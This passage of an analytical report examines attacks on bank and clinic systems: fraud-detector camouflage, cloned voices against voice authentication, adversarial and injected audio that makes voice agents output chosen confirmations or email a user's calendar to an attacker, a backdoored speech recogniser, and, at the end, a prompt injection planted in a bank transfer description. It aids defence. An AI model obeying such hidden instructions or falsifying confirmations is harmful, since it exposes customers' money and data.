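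Two other papers study hypothetical behaviour. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (2026) simulates hospitals that respond to payment rules, partly by upcoding. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) considers AI scribes, which write up medical visits and can suggest billing codes. If many scribes learned the same profitable billing patterns, bills would rise together, and insurers' models trained on those bills might learn to refuse more of them. This could happen without either side intending an attack, and tests of any single system would miss the problem.

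More direct evidence of camouflage comes from outside medicine. *Grad* (2025) reports real cases of fraudsters imitating ordinary users so closely that graph-based detectors struggled to tell them apart. The cases involved networks of users and transactions, where faking activity may be much cheaper than faking a medical claim.

### Checking a claim against its surroundings

Choi and colleagues suggest looking for suspicious groups instead of judging nodes one by one, and training detectors on simulated attacks, but they tested neither idea. *Feature-Context Consistency* tests a different defence, a detector that learns how the attributes of legitimate accounts relate to the average attributes of their neighbours. It then scores each account with and without its neighbours and flags those whose neighbours add too little to the score. On a graph of 153,000 Ethereum cryptocurrency wallets,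 the neighbours of a typical legitimate wallet added 1,046 points, compared with 28 for a simulated fraudulent one.

The detector needs no fraud labels, so it would suit insurers that wait years for them. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of legitimate accounts, it caught at least 88% of each of four types of simulated attack, both on the Ethereum graph and on a graph of 11,000 Reddit users. The hardest type to catch was Relation Camouflage, in which a fraudster links to the ten best-connected legitimate accounts.

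The detector also caught this attack only 39% of the time in the earlier test, where 10% of its training pool was fraud. The false positive rate on the Ethereum graph fell in that test too, from 4.6% to 2.7%, so part of the lost detection came from a more lenient threshold. An insurer could tighten the threshold, but it would first have to realise that its training pool contained so much fraud.

None of these tests used medical claims. On a third graph, of Yelp reviews, the detector caught only 15% to 42% of cases in three of the four attacks. Reviewers working together had left fake reviews that fitted their surroundings slightly better than honest ones did. An established claims ring might look similar, which is a reason for caution. The attack most like MonTi surrounds a fraudster with 50 decoys that are all linked to each other. The detector caught 15% of these cases on Yelp, while three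 ordinary GNNs trained on labelled fraud caught between 94% and 100%. Where labels exist, an insurer would therefore do better to use both kinds of detector than to replace one with the other.

Combining several GNNs may help less. In *Evi-VN*, Tao, Wu and Jiang (2026) found that different GNNs tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases. Their method adds evidence from records, text, images and audio to the graph only for those cases. They tested it on bots, fake reviews, refund claims and telephone fraud.

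A medical insurer that did the same would have to trust the extra evidence, including images like the altered mole. Finlayson and colleagues propose that clinics store a digital fingerprint of each image when it is taken, so that investigators can later check whether anyone has changed it. This would reveal noise added afterwards, but not that a genuine photograph shows another patient's mole.

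## Cloned voices against voice identification by telephone

Nobody says a sentence the same way twice, so a bank that identifies callers by voice has to accept a near match, whereas a clinic that fingerprints an image file can require an exact one. A cloned voice therefore only has to be close enough to the customer's. In 2023 a reporter used a cloned voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank. Since then, some experts have called on banks to stop using voice identification, while many banks and suppliers defend it as one check among several.

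### Comparing two voices

The customer first enrols by speaking for perhaps half a minute. A neural network turns the recording into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that describes the voice rather than the words. *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (Kassis and Hengartner, 2023) explains that a voiceprint reflects both the shape of the speaker's vocal tract and habits such as accent and rhythm.

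On the next call, the same network turns the caller's speech into a second list, and the software works out how similar the two are. A common measure is cosine similarity:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity between two voiceprints, each a list of numbers, is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Real voiceprints contain many numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the enrolled voiceprint is (3, 4) and the caller's is (4, 3), the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. If the caller's is (4, −2), the similarity is about 0.18.

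The system accepts the caller if the similarity reaches a threshold. In Amazon's Voice ID, a product for contact centres, the threshold was a whole number from 0 to 100, according to AWS's *AuthenticationConfiguration*. (AWS is Amazon's cloud-computing business.)

A higher threshold keeps out more impostors but also turns away more customers, such as those with a cold or a bad line. The invented figures below are for a bank that tests its system on 10,000 genuine callers and 10,000 impostors.

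| Threshold | Impostors accepted | Genuine callers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 300 (3%) | 50 (0.5%) |
| 0.50 | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| 0.60 | 1 (0.01%) | 600 (6%) |

The middle column shows false acceptance rates and the last column shows false rejection rates. Researchers often summarise a system by its equal error rate, the value at which the two rates are the same, which is 1% here. A bank might prefer the highest threshold, even though it would annoy more customers by wrongly rejecting them.

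In ordinary tests of voice identification, the impostors speak in their own voices. A false acceptance rate of 0.01% from such a test therefore measures how often the bank's system mistakes a stranger's natural voice for the customer's, not how often it would accept a clone.

Some systems ask for the same phrase on every call, which a thief could record and replay. Others accept any speech, and others ask the caller to repeat a random phrase and check the words with speech recognition. A random phrase defeats a simple recording, but synthetic speech can contain whatever words the system asks for.

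### Listening for a machine

An anti-spoofing detector looks for signs that software made the speech, such as pauses that are too quiet or a lack of room echo, regardless of whose voice it is. Its score is separate from the similarity score. AWS's *VoiceSpoofingRisk* describes such a score, from 0 to 100, for the likelihood that the voice is fake. A system that uses both scores admits only callers who pass both checks.

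The telephone makes both jobs harder. Phone carriers typically sample sound 8,000 times a second, half the rate of the recordings that Kassis and Hengartner used. Digital audio can only hold frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so a call loses everything above 4,000 hertz, possibly including some of the traces the detector needs. Compression and lost fragments distort the rest. This also damages the clone, so it isn't clear in advance whether the phone line helps the bank or the thief.

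### The Lloyds test

In February 2023 the reporter Joseph Cox described in Vice how he had used a clone of his own voice to get into his Lloyds account by phone. He made the clone with a free online service from about five minutes of his speech. The bank's system asked for his date of birth, which he typed in, and then asked him to say "my voice is my password". He played the synthetic version from his computer, and the system accepted it and gave him access to his balances and a list of recent transactions.

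The first few attempts failed, and Cox had to adjust the clone before one worked. The successful attempt shows that a deployed bank system could accept a synthetic voice made with a cheap consumer tool, but one success after an unstated number of failures is too little to estimate a success rate.

Cox also had some advantages over a thief. He could record himself cleanly for as long as he liked, and he knew his own date of birth, although he points out that a thief can often find one in leaked data. If he rang from his usual phone, a check on the number would also have passed. Looking at balances is less serious than moving money, and the test didn't show whether Lloyds would have asked for further proof of identity before a transfer.

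Lloyds replied that Voice ID was optional and more secure than questions about personal details, and that it used several layers of protection. The bank said it was aware of synthetic voices and was deploying countermeasures, but had not seen anyone use one to defraud its customers.

### Getting past both checks

Researchers had beaten speaker verification with synthetic speech before Cox did. Kassis and Hengartner report that the attacks in *Hello, It's Me* (Wenger and colleagues, 2021) had a 100% success rate against Resemblyzer, an open-source verifier. Meanwhile, suppliers had begun adding anti-spoofing detectors. Kassis and Hengartner set out to beat the verifier, the detector and the random-phrase check with the same piece of audio.

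Kassis and Hengartner assume a black-box attacker who sees only whether the system accepts or rejects each attempt, and who gets three or six attempts. The attacker also needs about 15 minutes of the victim's speech to make a good clone. The attack then alters the synthetic speech to remove or mask the traces that detectors commonly rely on, without using a surrogate of the detector. Kassis and Hengartner also tried using surrogates, but found that attacks made against one detector transferred poorly to others, unlike some of the attacks on fraud detectors.

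The study tested 474 synthetic clips of 48 speakers, made by 13 methods. The researchers chose the clips by ear from a few thousand, looking for fakes that would fool a person, so the clips were better than average. They tested the clips on five speaker verifiers, including Amazon's Voice ID and Resemblyzer, and on 14 detectors from academic research. Makers of commercial detectors didn't reply to requests to test their products.

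Before any alteration, the verifiers accepted between 60% and 99.8% of the clips, but the detectors accepted only 2% to 4%, so the detectors provided most of the protection. After the alterations, the detectors accepted between 11.6% and 65.8%, and the verifiers still accepted at least 65%.

The next table shows the chance of getting past three checks together: Amazon's Voice ID, one of the detectors, and the phrase check. Voice ID had no detector of its own at the time.

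| Detector added to Voice ID | Unaltered clips, 3 / 6 attempts | Altered clips, 3 / 6 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| LCNN | 1.91% / 3.78% | 4.90% / 9.55% |
| WAV2VEC | 4.43% / 8.67% | 8.62% / 16.49% |
| AASIST | 2.56% / 5.05% | 30.21% / 51.30% |
| MCG | 1.91% / 3.78% | 71.63% / 91.95% |
| SSNet | 4.43% / 8.67% | 78.83% / 95.52% |

Across all 70 pairs of verifier and detector, the altered clips' success rate after six attempts ranged from 9.55% to 99.33%. The abstract quotes the higher figure. The paper's text gives 15.55% as the rate for the most secure pair, but three pairs in the detailed results had lower rates.

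Kassis and Hengartner measured the success rate *p* of one attempt and calculated the rate for *n* attempts as 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, without testing consecutive attempts. For Voice ID with MCG, *p* is about 34%, which gives 72% after three attempts and 92% after six. The formula assumes that a failure doesn't make the next attempt any less likely to succeed. Kassis and Hengartner defend this by arguing that an attacker can keep changing the cloning method or the recordings used for cloning. But if a detector recognises something common to all of the attacker's clips, the later attempts will mostly fail too. In the extreme case, the success rate after six attempts would still be 34%. The true rate after six attempts is probably between 34% and 92%.

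Those results also assume that the audio reaches the bank intact through an app. For phone calls, Kassis and Hengartner tested only the detectors, not the whole chain. Only eight of the 14 worked well enough over the phone to include, and they accepted between 6% and 57% of the altered clips.

Three of the eight detectors accepted fewer of the altered clips by phone than through the app, and the other five accepted more, although Kassis and Hengartner describe the attack as less successful by phone. WAV2VEC, which was designed for phone audio, was one of the three, accepting 6.0% instead of 11.6%. Some of the increase for the other five may come from the new thresholds that Kassis and Hengartner set for phone calls. A contact centre therefore shouldn't apply the 99% figure to its own calls, but it also can't rely on the phone line for protection.

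Kassis and Hengartner told Amazon what they had found, and Amazon added a detector to Voice ID, which they did not test.

### New voice generators

The synthetic clips in that study came from a 2019 collection and were already old when the study was published. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used newer methods in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*. They cloned the voices of 50 Mandarin speakers with three open-source systems, two that turn text into speech and one that converts one person's voice into another's.

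The verifier, set to let in only one impostor in 10,000, accepted 43.1% of the clones from the voice converter, and 56.2% and 82.7% of those from the two text-to-speech systems. The clones' similarity to the real speakers averaged between 0.56 and 0.68, while two recordings of the same person typically score between 0.6 and 0.8. Any threshold high enough to stop most of the clones would have rejected many genuine customers too.

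Hong and colleagues tested a verifier they had trained themselves, using a standard design and public data, although the abstract calls the verifiers "commercial". The results may well apply to some commercial products, but the experiment didn't test any. Each clone was based on 20 minutes of speech, although the abstract mentions "very small samples". One of the cloning systems can work with as little as 30 seconds, but a thief with only a voicemail greeting would probably do worse than with 20 minutes of speech.

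In the study's other experiment, Hong and colleagues trained an anti-spoofing detector on real speech and on clones from the same three systems, then tested it under various conditions.

| Test | Equal error rate |
|---|---|
| New speakers, same three generators | 0.83% |
| English speech from a 2021 collection | 3.48% |
| A second English collection from 2021 | 4.59% |
| Same generators, with background noise | 16.24% |
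| Same noise, after training on noisy speech | 2.55% |
| Eight generators not used in training | 24.84% |

An equal error rate of 24.84% means that the detector passed about a quarter of the fakes (about 42 of 169) and flagged about a quarter of the real recordings (about 39 of 157). With a sample this small, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 32%, but even 19% is far higher than 0.83%.

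Training largely fixed the problem of background noise, but a bank can't train a detector on a generator that doesn't exist yet. Hong and colleagues say that new designs appear every month, while retraining a detector can take months or years. They believe the detector had mostly learned the quirks of the three systems it was trained on.

A supplier that trained on dozens of generators, rather than three, might do better. The 2023 study offers some support for this. Its detectors were also tested on generators they had not been trained on, but most had been trained on several others from the same collection, and they passed only 2% to 4% of the unaltered fake clips. That test was easier, however, because the fakes came from the same collection as the training clips and were of a similar age.

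A bank also couldn't reproduce the 24.84% on live calls, because finding that threshold requires labelled examples from the new generators. Until somebody noticed a problem, the bank would keep the old threshold, and its errors might be mostly missed fakes or mostly false alarms. If the detector scored the new fakes as more human than the old ones, it could miss far more than a quarter of them without raising more false alarms than usual.

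### A million genuine calls

As with rare fraud, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when clones are rare. Suppose a contact centre takes a million genuine calls and 100 cloned ones, and its detector catches 90% of the clones and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine callers. It raises 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are real.

The table repeats the calculation with the two extreme error rates from Hong and colleagues' experiment.

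| Detector | False alarms | Clones caught | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false alarms, 90% detection | 10,000 | 90 | 0.89% |
| Known generators, 0.83% error | 8,300 | 99 | 1.18% |
| New generators, 24.84% error | 248,400 | 75 | 0.03% |

A detector that catches 90 clones can wrongly flag only 90 of the million genuine callers, or about one in 11,000, if half of its alarms are to be real. None of the detectors above has a false-alarm rate near that low.

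If staff spent five minutes on each of the 10,090 alarms, they would need about 840 hours to find 90 clones. They would also get used to false alarms and might start accepting callers without checking them. An alarm is therefore a poor reason to lock an account, but can be a good reason to ask for another proof of identity.

The bank can also limit the alarms to calls where a clone could do real damage. Suppose 2% of genuine callers want to pay someone new, compared with 80% of callers with cloned voices. If the bank acts only on alarms from those calls, it will get 200 false alarms and catch 72 clones, so 26% of the alarms will be real. It will miss 18 clones that the detector would have flagged on other calls, including any thief who only wanted to look at the account. (All of these numbers are invented, including the 100 clones per million calls. The real rate could be much lower.)

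### The argument over voice as a credential

On 22 July 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told bankers and regulators at a Federal Reserve conference that he was terrified that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authority to move a lot of money. "AI has fully defeated that," he said (Lichtenberg, 2025, *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*). OpenAI had advised businesses in April 2024 to phase out voice authentication, ahead of the planned release of its own voice-cloning tool. After the Lloyds test, the security specialist Rachel Tobac recommended that organisations switch from voice authentication to multi-factor authentication, which requires at least two different kinds of proof.

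Most bankers don't dispute that cloned voices can work. In American Banker's *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, Jim Mortensen of the research firm Datos Insights says the industry has long known that fraudsters can fool voice identification. He recommends combining it with a PIN or security question, deepfake detection, and signals such as how a customer types. Adam Gill of Stearns Bank also wants to keep biometrics and add other checks. Suppliers agree. ValidSoft, which sells voice biometrics with built-in deepfake detection, argues that the technology works only when every part of it is good.

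The strongest argument for banks keeping voice identification is that the usual alternative is also weak. A bank that drops it may go back to asking for dates of birth and addresses, which thieves can buy. James Lee of the Identity Theft Resource Center told KQED that all of that data had been compromised. The US Social Security Administration acknowledged in *Correcting the Record About Social Security Direct Deposit and Telephone Services* (March 2025) that asking identifying questions by phone was no longer enough to prevent fraud. About 40% of its direct deposit fraud involved someone phoning to change the bank details. Finding a recording and cloning the voice is at least more work for a thief than reading out a date of birth.

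The risk from a cloned voice depends largely on the other checks a caller must pass. Suppose a clone gets past the voice check half the time. If the only other check is a date of birth, which the thief can find for 90% of customers, 45% of attempts will succeed. If it is a one-time code that the thief can intercept 2% of the time, 1% will succeed. The Lloyds system that Cox got into checked the caller's voice and date of birth.

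Some banks also use voice to replace another security check. The Swiss bank PostFinance tells customers in *Authentication with voice recognition* that those with a voiceprint no longer have to answer questions about themselves or their account. This saves time and may be safer against a thief who knows the answers, but it lets a thief with a good voice clone do more than if the questions were still asked.

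Altman and the bankers quoted in *American Banker* disagree less than they seem to, because he objected to accepting a voiceprint as enough to move a lot of money, and they don't recommend relying on voice alone. The evidence supports using a matching voice as a weak sign that the caller is genuine when routing a call or giving out opening hours, and requiring another check before a payment. A mismatch is still useful, because a thief who hasn't made a clone will usually fail the voice check.

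One option besides voice is a passkey, a secret cryptographic key stored on the customer's device. The device proves it holds the key without revealing it, so sounding like the customer doesn't help an attacker. An expert quoted by Biometric Update in January 2026 said deepfakes can't yet spoof this kind of cryptography. Passkeys are harder to use on a phone call than in an app, and they don't help a customer who is calling because they have lost their phone. According to Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, the consultant Matt Smallman sees a missed opportunity in the phone networks, which could confirm to the bank which device is calling but mostly don't share that information.

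### Are there documented losses?

There is very little published evidence of theft by this route. Cox broke into his own account, and reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* also got past a bank's voice check in 2023, but neither case was a crime. Lloyds said in 2023, when good clones were harder to make, that criminals found synthetic voices less attractive than other methods and that Voice ID had significantly reduced fraud in its phone banking.

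Larger figures tend to include more than cloned voices used against voice identification. In a spring 2025 survey by *American Banker*, a third of 125 executives in banking and payments said they had experienced deepfake attacks and changed their processes as a result. The survey didn't separate clones that fooled a voice check from fake videos or calls that fooled a person. The article on the survey also cites Deloitte's forecast that US fraud losses involving generative AI, a much broader category, will rise from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027.

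Banks may also be missing some cases. When a clone succeeds, the bank's records show a verified customer, and unless someone examines a recording of the call, the theft may look like the work of a relative or a false claim by the customer. But Mitchell argues that the biggest danger from synthetic speech is that it will help scammers trick people, and a thief who can persuade a customer to make a payment doesn't need to get past the bank's voice check.

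### Who has withdrawn it

The clearest withdrawals have been by the large cloud companies.

AWS stopped accepting new customers for Voice ID on 20 May 2025 and set 20 May 2026 as the end of support. Google removed references to its Speaker ID product from its website in July 2025, according to Mitchell. Microsoft's *What is speaker recognition?* gives 30 September 2025 as the retirement date for Azure's speaker recognition service. Microsoft also owns Nuance, whose Gatekeeper product once dominated the market. Resemble AI's *The Gen AI First Alternative to Nuance Gatekeeper*, a competitor's sales page, gives December 2025 as the end of Microsoft's support for the cloud version and June 2026 for the version that runs on customers' own machines.

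These companies had reasons besides cloning to leave. Voice biometrics was a small market in which each customer needed a lot of help, which didn't suit companies that sell standard services at scale. Smallman told Mitchell that Amazon and Google had offered cheap, adequate products without the synthetic-speech detection that top banks needed, and that the growing risk of an embarrassing failure made it easier to leave. In Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop*, another consultant, Simon Marchand, blames a lack of investment. Amazon recommended Pindrop, a voice-biometrics company, as a replacement, which also suggests that it had not given up on the technology.

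Microsoft has since returned to voice biometrics. *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026), a notice to customers dated 12 August, announced the feature for Microsoft's contact-centre software, with general release planned for 15 September. It can verify callers who are talking to a person or to an AI agent. Microsoft describes one-time passwords and security questions as optional additions, so each business will decide whether a voice is enough to verify a caller.

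Banks have been less public about their decisions than suppliers have been, and there is no good count of how many have dropped voice identification. Some adopted it after the Lloyds test. Biometric Update reported that Bank of Ireland announced in May 2024 that it would introduce voice identification for phone calls. A decision by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service describes voice recognition as one of several ways Halifax, part of the same group as Lloyds, can verify its customers.

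In May 2025 Switzerland's data protection commissioner ordered PostFinance to get customers' express consent before creating voiceprints, and to delete those it had created without consent (FDPIC, 2025). PostFinance appealed, arguing that its system complied with the law and spared customers many identification questions.

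## Altered audio against speech recognition and voice agents

Altered audio attacks the contact-centre software that works out what a caller is saying. It can use anyone's voice, unlike voice cloning, which a thief uses to pass the check on who is calling. A recording might sound to a person like a routine question about a balance, while the model responds as if the caller had the authority to make a transfer.

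An attacker often doesn't need to alter the audio. Hepburn (2026), in *Configure input guardrails for an OpenShift AI voice agent*, used ordinary prompt injection on a demonstration agent, getting it to sell a pizza for one dollar by telling it to disregard its instructions. Promptfoo's *Voice Agent Behavioral Bypass* (2026), an entry in a database of language-model weaknesses, summarises a study of seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and describes how callers can get past such agents' identity checks over several turns, for example to obtain an unauthorised increase in a credit limit. These attempts are visible in a call transcript, so altering the audio is mainly useful to an attacker who wants to get past a transcript check or a human listener.

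### Making a model output a chosen text

The attacker starts with a recording *x* and the text *y* that the model should produce. Software then looks for a small change to the sound, *δ*:

minimise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here *f* is the model and *L* measures how far its output is from *y*. The limit *ε* on the size of the change is a rough proxy for how audible the change is. With white-box access, the software can calculate how to adjust each of the thousands of numbers that describe a second of sound, and it repeats this until the model outputs the chosen text.

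Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 that altered audio can fool DeepSpeech, an open-source speech recogniser. They had white-box access and fed the altered files directly into the model. *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) reviews related attacks. *Hidden Voice Commands* (2016) used mangled speech, played through the air, to control phone assistants. *CommanderSong* (2018) hid commands in music. Other researchers simulated a room's echo during the optimisation so that the change would survive a loudspeaker and a microphone. *Devil's Whisper* (2020) attacked commercial devices as black boxes.

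### Why the phone line used to help

Most of that work ignored codecs, the software that compresses sound for transmission. Codecs save space by discarding detail that listeners are unlikely to miss, such as an attacker's inaudible changes.

As a toy example, suppose a codec rounds every value to the nearest 10. It stores 42 as 40, and if an attacker raises the value to 44, it still stores 40, so the change is lost. A change to 46 would survive because the codec would store 50, but larger changes are easier to hear. The phone line's 4,000-hertz limit and noise can remove more of the change.

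In 2020 Andronic and colleagues found that converting recordings to MP3 removed changes meant to fool DeepSpeech. A later tool, WaveGuard, used this fragility to detect attacks by transcribing a recording before and after distorting it and treating a large difference between the transcripts as a sign of tampering. In 2025 Sadasivan and colleagues reported that their own attack on audio language models, which take in sound directly, almost completely failed after a neural codec compressed the audio.

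### An attack designed to survive compression

The May 2026 study by Roh and colleagues changed this. Their attack, CodecAttack, uses EnCodec, a neural codec that turns sound into a compact set of numbers and back again. Instead of altering the sound, the attacker alters those numbers, so the change takes a form that codecs tend to preserve. During the optimisation, the software also repeatedly compresses the result with Opus, a codec used for internet calls and voice notes:

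minimise L(f(C(D(z + δ))), y), with every value of δ between −ε and ε

*z* is the set of numbers for the original recording, *D* turns numbers back into sound, and *C* is compression by Opus at a bitrate that the software picks at random each time. (The bitrate is the amount of data per second. Lower bitrates discard more.)

The researchers attacked three open models. In their simulated bank, the input was one of 50 recordings of routine requests, and the target was a reply such as a transfer confirmation. An attack succeeded only if the model's output contained the target text word for word. They optimised against Opus alone and used MP3 and AAC-LC to test whether the attack carried over to other codecs.

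| Compression | Qwen2-Audio, CodecAttack | Qwen2-Audio, ordinary attack | Qwen2.5-Omni, CodecAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, 64 kbps | 80% | 24% | 76% |
| Opus, 128 kbps | 88% | 26% | 82% |
| MP3, 64 kbps | 74% | 22% | 80% |
| MP3, 128 kbps | 88% | 24% | 82% |
| AAC-LC, 64 kbps | 2% | 0% | 54% |
| AAC-LC, 128 kbps | 2% | 0% | 66% |

The ordinary attack, used as the control, altered the sound directly but had the same training against Opus and the same overall strength as CodecAttack, so the gap between them comes from the kind of change each made. CodecAttack put 88.4% of its energy below 4,000 hertz, where codecs keep the most detail, compared with 70.1% for the control. Training against compression mattered too. In a test with music, CodecAttack never succeeded at 32 kbps or below without that training, but succeeded up to 60% of the time with it.

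The abstract reports an average success rate of 85.5% on Opus at moderate bitrates, but a bank call could be harder to attack. At 16 kbps, the success rate for bank requests on Qwen2.5-Omni was 36%. The third model, Audio Flamingo 3, was difficult to steer towards the longer banking replies, and AAC-LC almost entirely prevented the attack on two of the three models. In a simulated job interview, the success rate on uncompressed audio was 84% with English speech but 21% with Mandarin. The study didn't test G.711, the standard codec on ordinary phone lines. G.711 might preserve much of the change to the audio, since much of that change's energy is below 4,000 hertz.

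The attacker needed access to the model's internals. Recordings made for one model did not work on the other two, so a bank has some protection if its model is secret and unlike any published one.

The simulated bank also makes the threat look more direct than it is. The researchers measured the text the model produced, and no payment system acted on it. One type of target output disclosed a PIN, but the attacker writes the target in advance, so the model can only recite a PIN the attacker chose. A false confirmation would be more serious if another system relied on it.

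The change was also audible. Its power was roughly a quarter of the original recording's, although that measure may exaggerate the difference a listener would notice. The speech remained intelligible, and an automated line may have no human listener to notice the change.

### Recordings that come from someone else

A voice agent that can use tools is a more attractive target. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, studied an attacker who alters a recording that someone else then gives to an AI assistant. In a bank or clinic, this could be a voicemail that an employee uploads for a summary. The attacker doesn't know what the employee will ask, so they optimise the alteration to work across many possible requests. They also shape it to sound like the natural echo of a room.

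The attack worked on 13 open models, with average success rates of 79% to 96% across different kinds of misbehaviour. Three of the models could use tools. In the most elaborate test, the altered recording had to make the model look up the user's calendar and email the entries to the attacker. The success rate was 95% on Ultravox and 83% on Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% on Voxtral-Mini, which often prompted the user for confirmation before sending the email.

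The researchers then tested three commercial agents with recordings that had already worked on their own computers. The tool attacks succeeded 58% of the time on Microsoft's agent, and 65% and 41% of the time on two from Mistral. These are transfer rates, so they exclude recordings that had failed locally. The first two agents were versions of the open models that the researchers had optimised against, and the third shared its audio encoder (the part that first processes the sound) with one of them. A bank that rents a hosted version of a published model may therefore be giving attackers something close to white-box access. The results are much weaker evidence about models that are not closely related to a published one.

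### Check Point's warning

In November 2026 the security company Check Point warned that banks and insurers were increasingly connecting callers directly to models that process audio. According to IT Finanzmagazin's *Ton als Cyberwaffe* (2026), Check Point argues that this removes the transcript, the only place where text-based safeguards could work. It recommends guardrails that inspect the audio itself. Check Point sells security products, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

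The article doesn't name the research behind its figures. In one study, open-source audio models answered harmful questions more than two-thirds of the time. In another, researchers varied speed, pitch and background noise until a real-time voice model gave harmful answers to about 70% of such questions. These figures measure how often models give forbidden answers, not whether they would transfer a customer's money.

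The third figure is more relevant. A 0.64-second clip played before any speech made a widely used transcription model output nothing for more than 97% of the recordings tested. *Muting Whisper*, a 2024 paper by Raina and colleagues, is almost certainly the source. A safeguard that reads only the transcript receives no text and lets the call through, while the model behind it still receives the original audio.

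Ladner (2026), in *Audio-Prompt-Injektion*, quotes Check Point's Patrick Fetter as saying that misusing chatbots and voice bots on websites is currently the quickest route for criminals, but Fetter's statement includes no named victim. There appears to be no documented case of altered audio being used against a working bank or hospital phone line. The bank in the May study was simulated, and the attacks on commercial agents were tests by researchers. A real case might be hard to recognise because the recording could sound like an ordinary call, but criminals also have little reason to alter audio if they can persuade an agent just by talking to it.

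### Transcribing first or taking in sound directly

In the older design, the language model receives only the speech recogniser's transcript. Anything an attacker hides in the audio must appear in the transcript to influence the language model, so software can check it there and staff can read it later. The 0.64-second clip would leave the language model with nothing to act on, which could disrupt the service but wouldn't authorise anything.

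A model that takes in sound directly responds faster and more naturally, but it gives the operator no transcript to check before the model acts. The operator can run a separate speech recogniser alongside the model as a check, but an attacker can get past it with a recording that the recogniser mistranscribes and the model understands. Lakera's *The Expanding Attack Surface of Multimodal LLMs and How to Secure It*, a vendor's guide, describes heavy echo as having this effect. The recogniser should therefore block speech it can't transcribe, even though this will interrupt some honest customers on bad lines.

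Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Zscaler extends AI Guard to inspect audio before tools* that Zscaler now checks audio files with an open speech-recognition model from Nvidia before an AI tool receives them. Because the model is open, an attacker could test altered audio on a copy.

The older design relies on the recogniser to transcribe speech accurately. *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (Zorz, 2026) describes a speech model with a backdoor that makes it write a false transcript when it hears one person's voice. That transcript can tell an AI agent to move money. The attack needs two minutes of real audio. Checking the transcript for suspicious instructions might not help, since payment requests are normal at a bank, but comparing it with a transcript from another supplier's recogniser probably would.

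The table shows which defences suit each design.

| Defence | Transcribe first | Direct sound | What an informed attacker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-encode the audio | Yes | Yes | Optimise against the codec |
| Compare two recognisers | Yes | Only as an added guard | Optimise against both |
| Compare results before and after distortion | Yes | Poor results so far | Make changes that survive distortion |
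| Inspect the model's attention | Not applicable | Only with access to internals | Use a weaker attack |
| Repeat back critical details | Yes | Yes | Confirm them, if the attacker is the caller |

Re-encoding with AAC-LC would have stopped most of the simulated bank attacks on two of the three models. But Roh and colleagues had optimised the attacks only against Opus. An attacker who expected AAC-LC could optimise against it too, though nobody has shown how well that would work.

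Using two recognisers looks more promising, because the altered recordings in that study failed on other models. It would also create extra work, because if each recogniser gets the amount wrong in 2% of genuine calls, independently of the other, they will disagree in about 390 of every 10,000. An attacker who knows both models could try to fool them together, which Roh and colleagues suggest as a next step but did not test. The two recognisers should at least have different audio encoders, because the attack transferred well between Mistral's models.

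Chen and colleagues tested defences for models that take in sound directly. Warning the model about injected instructions made little difference to most attacks. Asking it to review its own answer caught 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of clean recordings. They also adapted WaveGuard, which normally compares transcripts, to compare the model's internal scores, but it did little better than chance.

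The best detector used the model's attention, meaning how much weight the model gave to the recording and how much to the user's request. It caught 93% of attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct. If the test contained equal numbers of clean and altered recordings, the detector wrongly flagged about 1.9% of the clean ones. At that rate, a million genuine calls would produce about 19,000 false alarms. When the attacker knew about the detector and altered the recording to draw less attention, the detector caught only 69% of attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. A bank that rents its model through an online service may not be able to see the attention weights this detector needs.

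### A payment and a dose

An attacker who can alter a customer's audio before it reaches the bank could turn a request to send €50 to a plumber into one to send €5,000 to another account. Repeating the details back to the customer should expose the change, but only if the bank's software takes them from the payment it is about to make. A hijacked model that writes its own summary could read out €50 and submit €5,000. Showing the payee and amount in the customer's banking app is safer still, because an attacker who controls only the audio can't change what the app displays.

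A customer's spoken "yes" to a bank's voice agent should release only the payment being confirmed. SafeBreach (2026) describes planting a hidden instruction in Google's Gemini assistant so that a harmless reply such as "Thanks" would make it open the windows of a house. The customer's "yes" could be misused the same way if the model determines what the word authorises. Ordinary code outside the model should match the confirmation to the stored payment.

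None of this helps if the thief is the caller, because the thief will confirm the details. The bank then has to rely on verifying the caller's identity and limiting what the agent can do.

When a speech recognition system gets a dose wrong, the cause is much more likely to be an ordinary mistake than an attack. "Fifteen milligrams" and "fifty milligrams" sound alike on a bad line, and a patient who wants more of a drug can lie without altering any audio. The same checks work for mistakes as for attacks. The system can read the number back as "one five" and compare it with the prescription, and a pharmacist can settle any difference.

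A symptom is harder to check because there may be no record to compare it with. Dropping "no" from "no chest pain" reverses the meaning. A phone service can either ask again in different words or have the patient press a key for yes or no, then pass the call to a nurse if the answers conflict. It should do the same when the transcript is blank, since the cause could be a bad line, a muting clip or a patient too ill to speak.

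## Instructions hidden in a bank transfer: the bunq assistant

An attacker can reach a bank's language model by sending a customer money. The sender can attach a short description to the payment, and the bank's assistant may read it if the customer later asks about recent payments. In April 2026 the security company Blue41 described how a transfer of €0.02 had turned the assistant of the Dutch online bank bunq into a channel for phishing, messages that trick people into giving away their login details.

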